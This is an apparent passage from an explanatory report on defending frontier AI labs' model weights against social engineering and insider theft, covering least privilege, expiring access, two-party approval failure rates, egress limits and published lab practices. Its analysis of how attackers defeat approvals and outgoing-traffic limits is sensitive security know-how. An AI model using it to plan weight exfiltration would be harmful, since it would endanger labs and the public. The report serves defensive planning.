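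A lab should concentrate on withholding details that reveal who has access and whom they trust. Mara's profile could describe her as an infrastructure engineer without mentioning storage. The lab could also list contributors to a technical report alphabetically instead of by team, keep work addresses out of public code, and ask vendors like Pellworth not to name it as a customer, none of which would slow research much.

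A lab that went further and stopped naming authors would lose some researchers to rivals, because researchers build careers on public credit. Hiding only the people who can access the weights could expose them, since a spy with last year's staff list could see whose profiles had disappeared.

### What can a deceived employee still do?

Czybik and colleagues consider technical limits more reliable than detection or awareness, because some people will always click. The most basic limit is least privilege. At Mara's lab, it could mean that she can replace disks and restart the storage servers but can't decrypt the files on them, so an intruder who takes over her account can't decrypt them either.

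Permissions can also expire. Suppose 60 people each need to read the weights on only five of the 250 working days in a year. If their permissions are permanent, all 60 accounts are worth stealing every day. If the permissions last only for the days they are needed, 1.2 people have them on an average working day (60 × 5/250). An intruder in one of the other accounts has to request access, which leaves a record and gives somebody a chance to refuse.

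Separate workstations protect people while they use such permissions. Mara would have one computer for email, web browsing and video calls, and another that can connect only to the storage systems. If she ran a fake recruiter's coding test on the first, the malware would not be on the second. This protection fails if she controls the second computer remotely from the first, because an intruder could then do the same. The extra machines cost little for 60 people, but copying error messages between them becomes a daily nuisance.

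Limits on outgoing data slow an attacker who has got past the other defences. They need to apply to the combined traffic from all the weight servers. If a limit of one megabit per second applied to each account separately, an attacker with ten accounts could copy a terabyte in just over nine days instead of three months. The lab also needs a faster route for moving models between its own data centres, and an attacker will try to get permission to use it.

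### When do two approvals fail together?

Two-party authorisation works best when the two approvers' mistakes are independent. In that case, if an attacker's request has a 10 percent chance of fooling each approver, it has a 1 percent chance (0.10 × 0.10) of fooling both.

The two approvers' decisions are no longer independent if an attacker tells both the same convincing story. For example, the attacker might claim that a data centre is failing and that the lab must copy a model elsewhere that night. On one day in ten there really is an outage, and both approvers believe the story. On the other nine days, neither does. Each person still approves 10 percent of such requests, but because they always agree, the chance of getting both approvals is also 10 percent, and the second approver adds no protection.

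Most real cases probably fall somewhere in between, partly because the second approver may assume that the first has already checked.

| Chance that the second person approves if the first has | Chance that both approve |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1% |
| 30% | 3% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 100% | 10% |

Stealing an account has a similar effect. If an intruder controls Mara's account and her approval counts as one of the two required, the intruder has to deceive only one more person. Letting the requester choose the approver is even worse. If each of 20 eligible colleagues had a 10 percent chance of agreeing, an intruder who asked them one at a time would have an 88 percent chance of finding one who agreed (1 − 0.9²⁰), unless somebody raised the alarm first.

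A lab can make the two approvals more independent by having the system pick an approver from another team. The system should show that person which files would move and where, because the destination is harder to fake than the explanation. For anything involving weights, the approver should also speak to the requester in person or call them on a number from the company directory. Emergency requests should need the same two approvals, since an attacker can invent an emergency.

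An attacker who can keep trying will eventually get past even independent approvers. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success, 50 attempts would have about a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so the lab should investigate refused requests rather than just close them. It also has to keep the number of requests low. If staff made 200 requests a day and each took five minutes to check, approvers would spend a combined 17 hours or so a day on them, and many would start approving requests without reading them.

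### What do the labs say they do?

Anthropic has published the most about these limits. Its 2025 account, mentioned earlier, describes two-party authorisation and limits on outgoing traffic. OpenAI said in 2024 that access to its weights required approval from more than one person. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models, uses RAND's security levels to set goals, but these don't show which controls are in place. Outsiders can't check how consistently any of the three companies applies its rules.

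In November 2026 the Financial Times described a different set of measures, aimed mainly at spies inside or near the offices. According to Constantin's summary of the report, OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. It has also hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI.

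Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. It told a newspaper that it strictly vets personnel, controls access and monitors for insider risks. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice a deputy director of the CIA.

OpenAI has reduced the number of employees who can see sensitive work or enter the places where colleagues may discuss it, a practice it calls "information tenting", according to a Financial Times report summarised by Futurism. OpenAI has also installed fingerprint scanners. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that researchers saw the alleged recording attempt at OpenAI as a reason for AI companies to control employees' access more tightly.

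Information tenting limits the damage from social engineering because employees can't give an impostor information they don't have. Physical access controls such as turnstiles don't stop phishing emails. Former intelligence officers may recognise an approach that an engineer would mistake for networking, though nobody has published evidence of how much they help.

Internal-risk monitoring, which looks for disloyal staff, could also help detect outsiders who have used deception to get into an employee's account. Such an intruder may search for files the employee has never needed or log in while she is asleep, and the software can detect this. But most of the people it flags will be innocent. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of a 5,000-person workforce each month, the lab would have to investigate 50 innocent people, perhaps without finding a spy.

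How the lab treats those 50 people affects its other defences. Employees who expect to be treated as suspects may hide a mistaken click instead of reporting it within minutes. Suspicion that falls mainly on foreign-born researchers would also drive away people the lab needs. The lab can reduce these harms by monitoring access to sensitive systems rather than private conversations, telling staff what it monitors, and promising not to punish anyone who reports their own mistake.

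### What do these defences cost?

The table compares the defences by whether they depend on someone recognising a deception. The entries on research speed and trust are judgments, since nobody has measured how the defences affect either at a frontier lab.

| Defence | Does it depend on a person spotting a fake? | Cost in research speed | Cost in staff trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes | Low; an hour a year for 5,000 people is about 2.5 working years | Some stress from test emails |
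| AI filters | Only for what they miss | Low, unless they hold up honest email | Low for work email, high for personal accounts |
| Less public information | Yes, though the fakes may be less convincing | Low for small changes, but hiding authors hurts recruitment | Researchers lose public credit |
| Least privilege | No, unless someone can be talked into granting more access | Moderate, from waiting for permissions | Low if executives follow the same rules |
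| Two-party authorisation | Partly, because an attacker can deceive both people | Moderate, high if it covers routine work | Low |
| Separate workstations | No | Moderate for the few people who need them | Low |
| Limits on outgoing data | No | Low to high, depending on how often models move | Low |
| Closed office zones | No | Moderate, because teams share fewer ideas | Moderate |
| Internal-risk monitoring | No, though analysts can misread an alert | Low | High |

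A lab can reduce many of these burdens by applying the strictest controls only to the weights. Most researchers can work through a restricted interface, so slow approvals and second computers would affect perhaps a few dozen people. Know-how is much harder to protect this way because researchers need to share it to do their jobs, and restricting it tightly would slow the whole lab. Protecting it will still depend partly on employees noticing when someone asking for information isn't who they claim to be.
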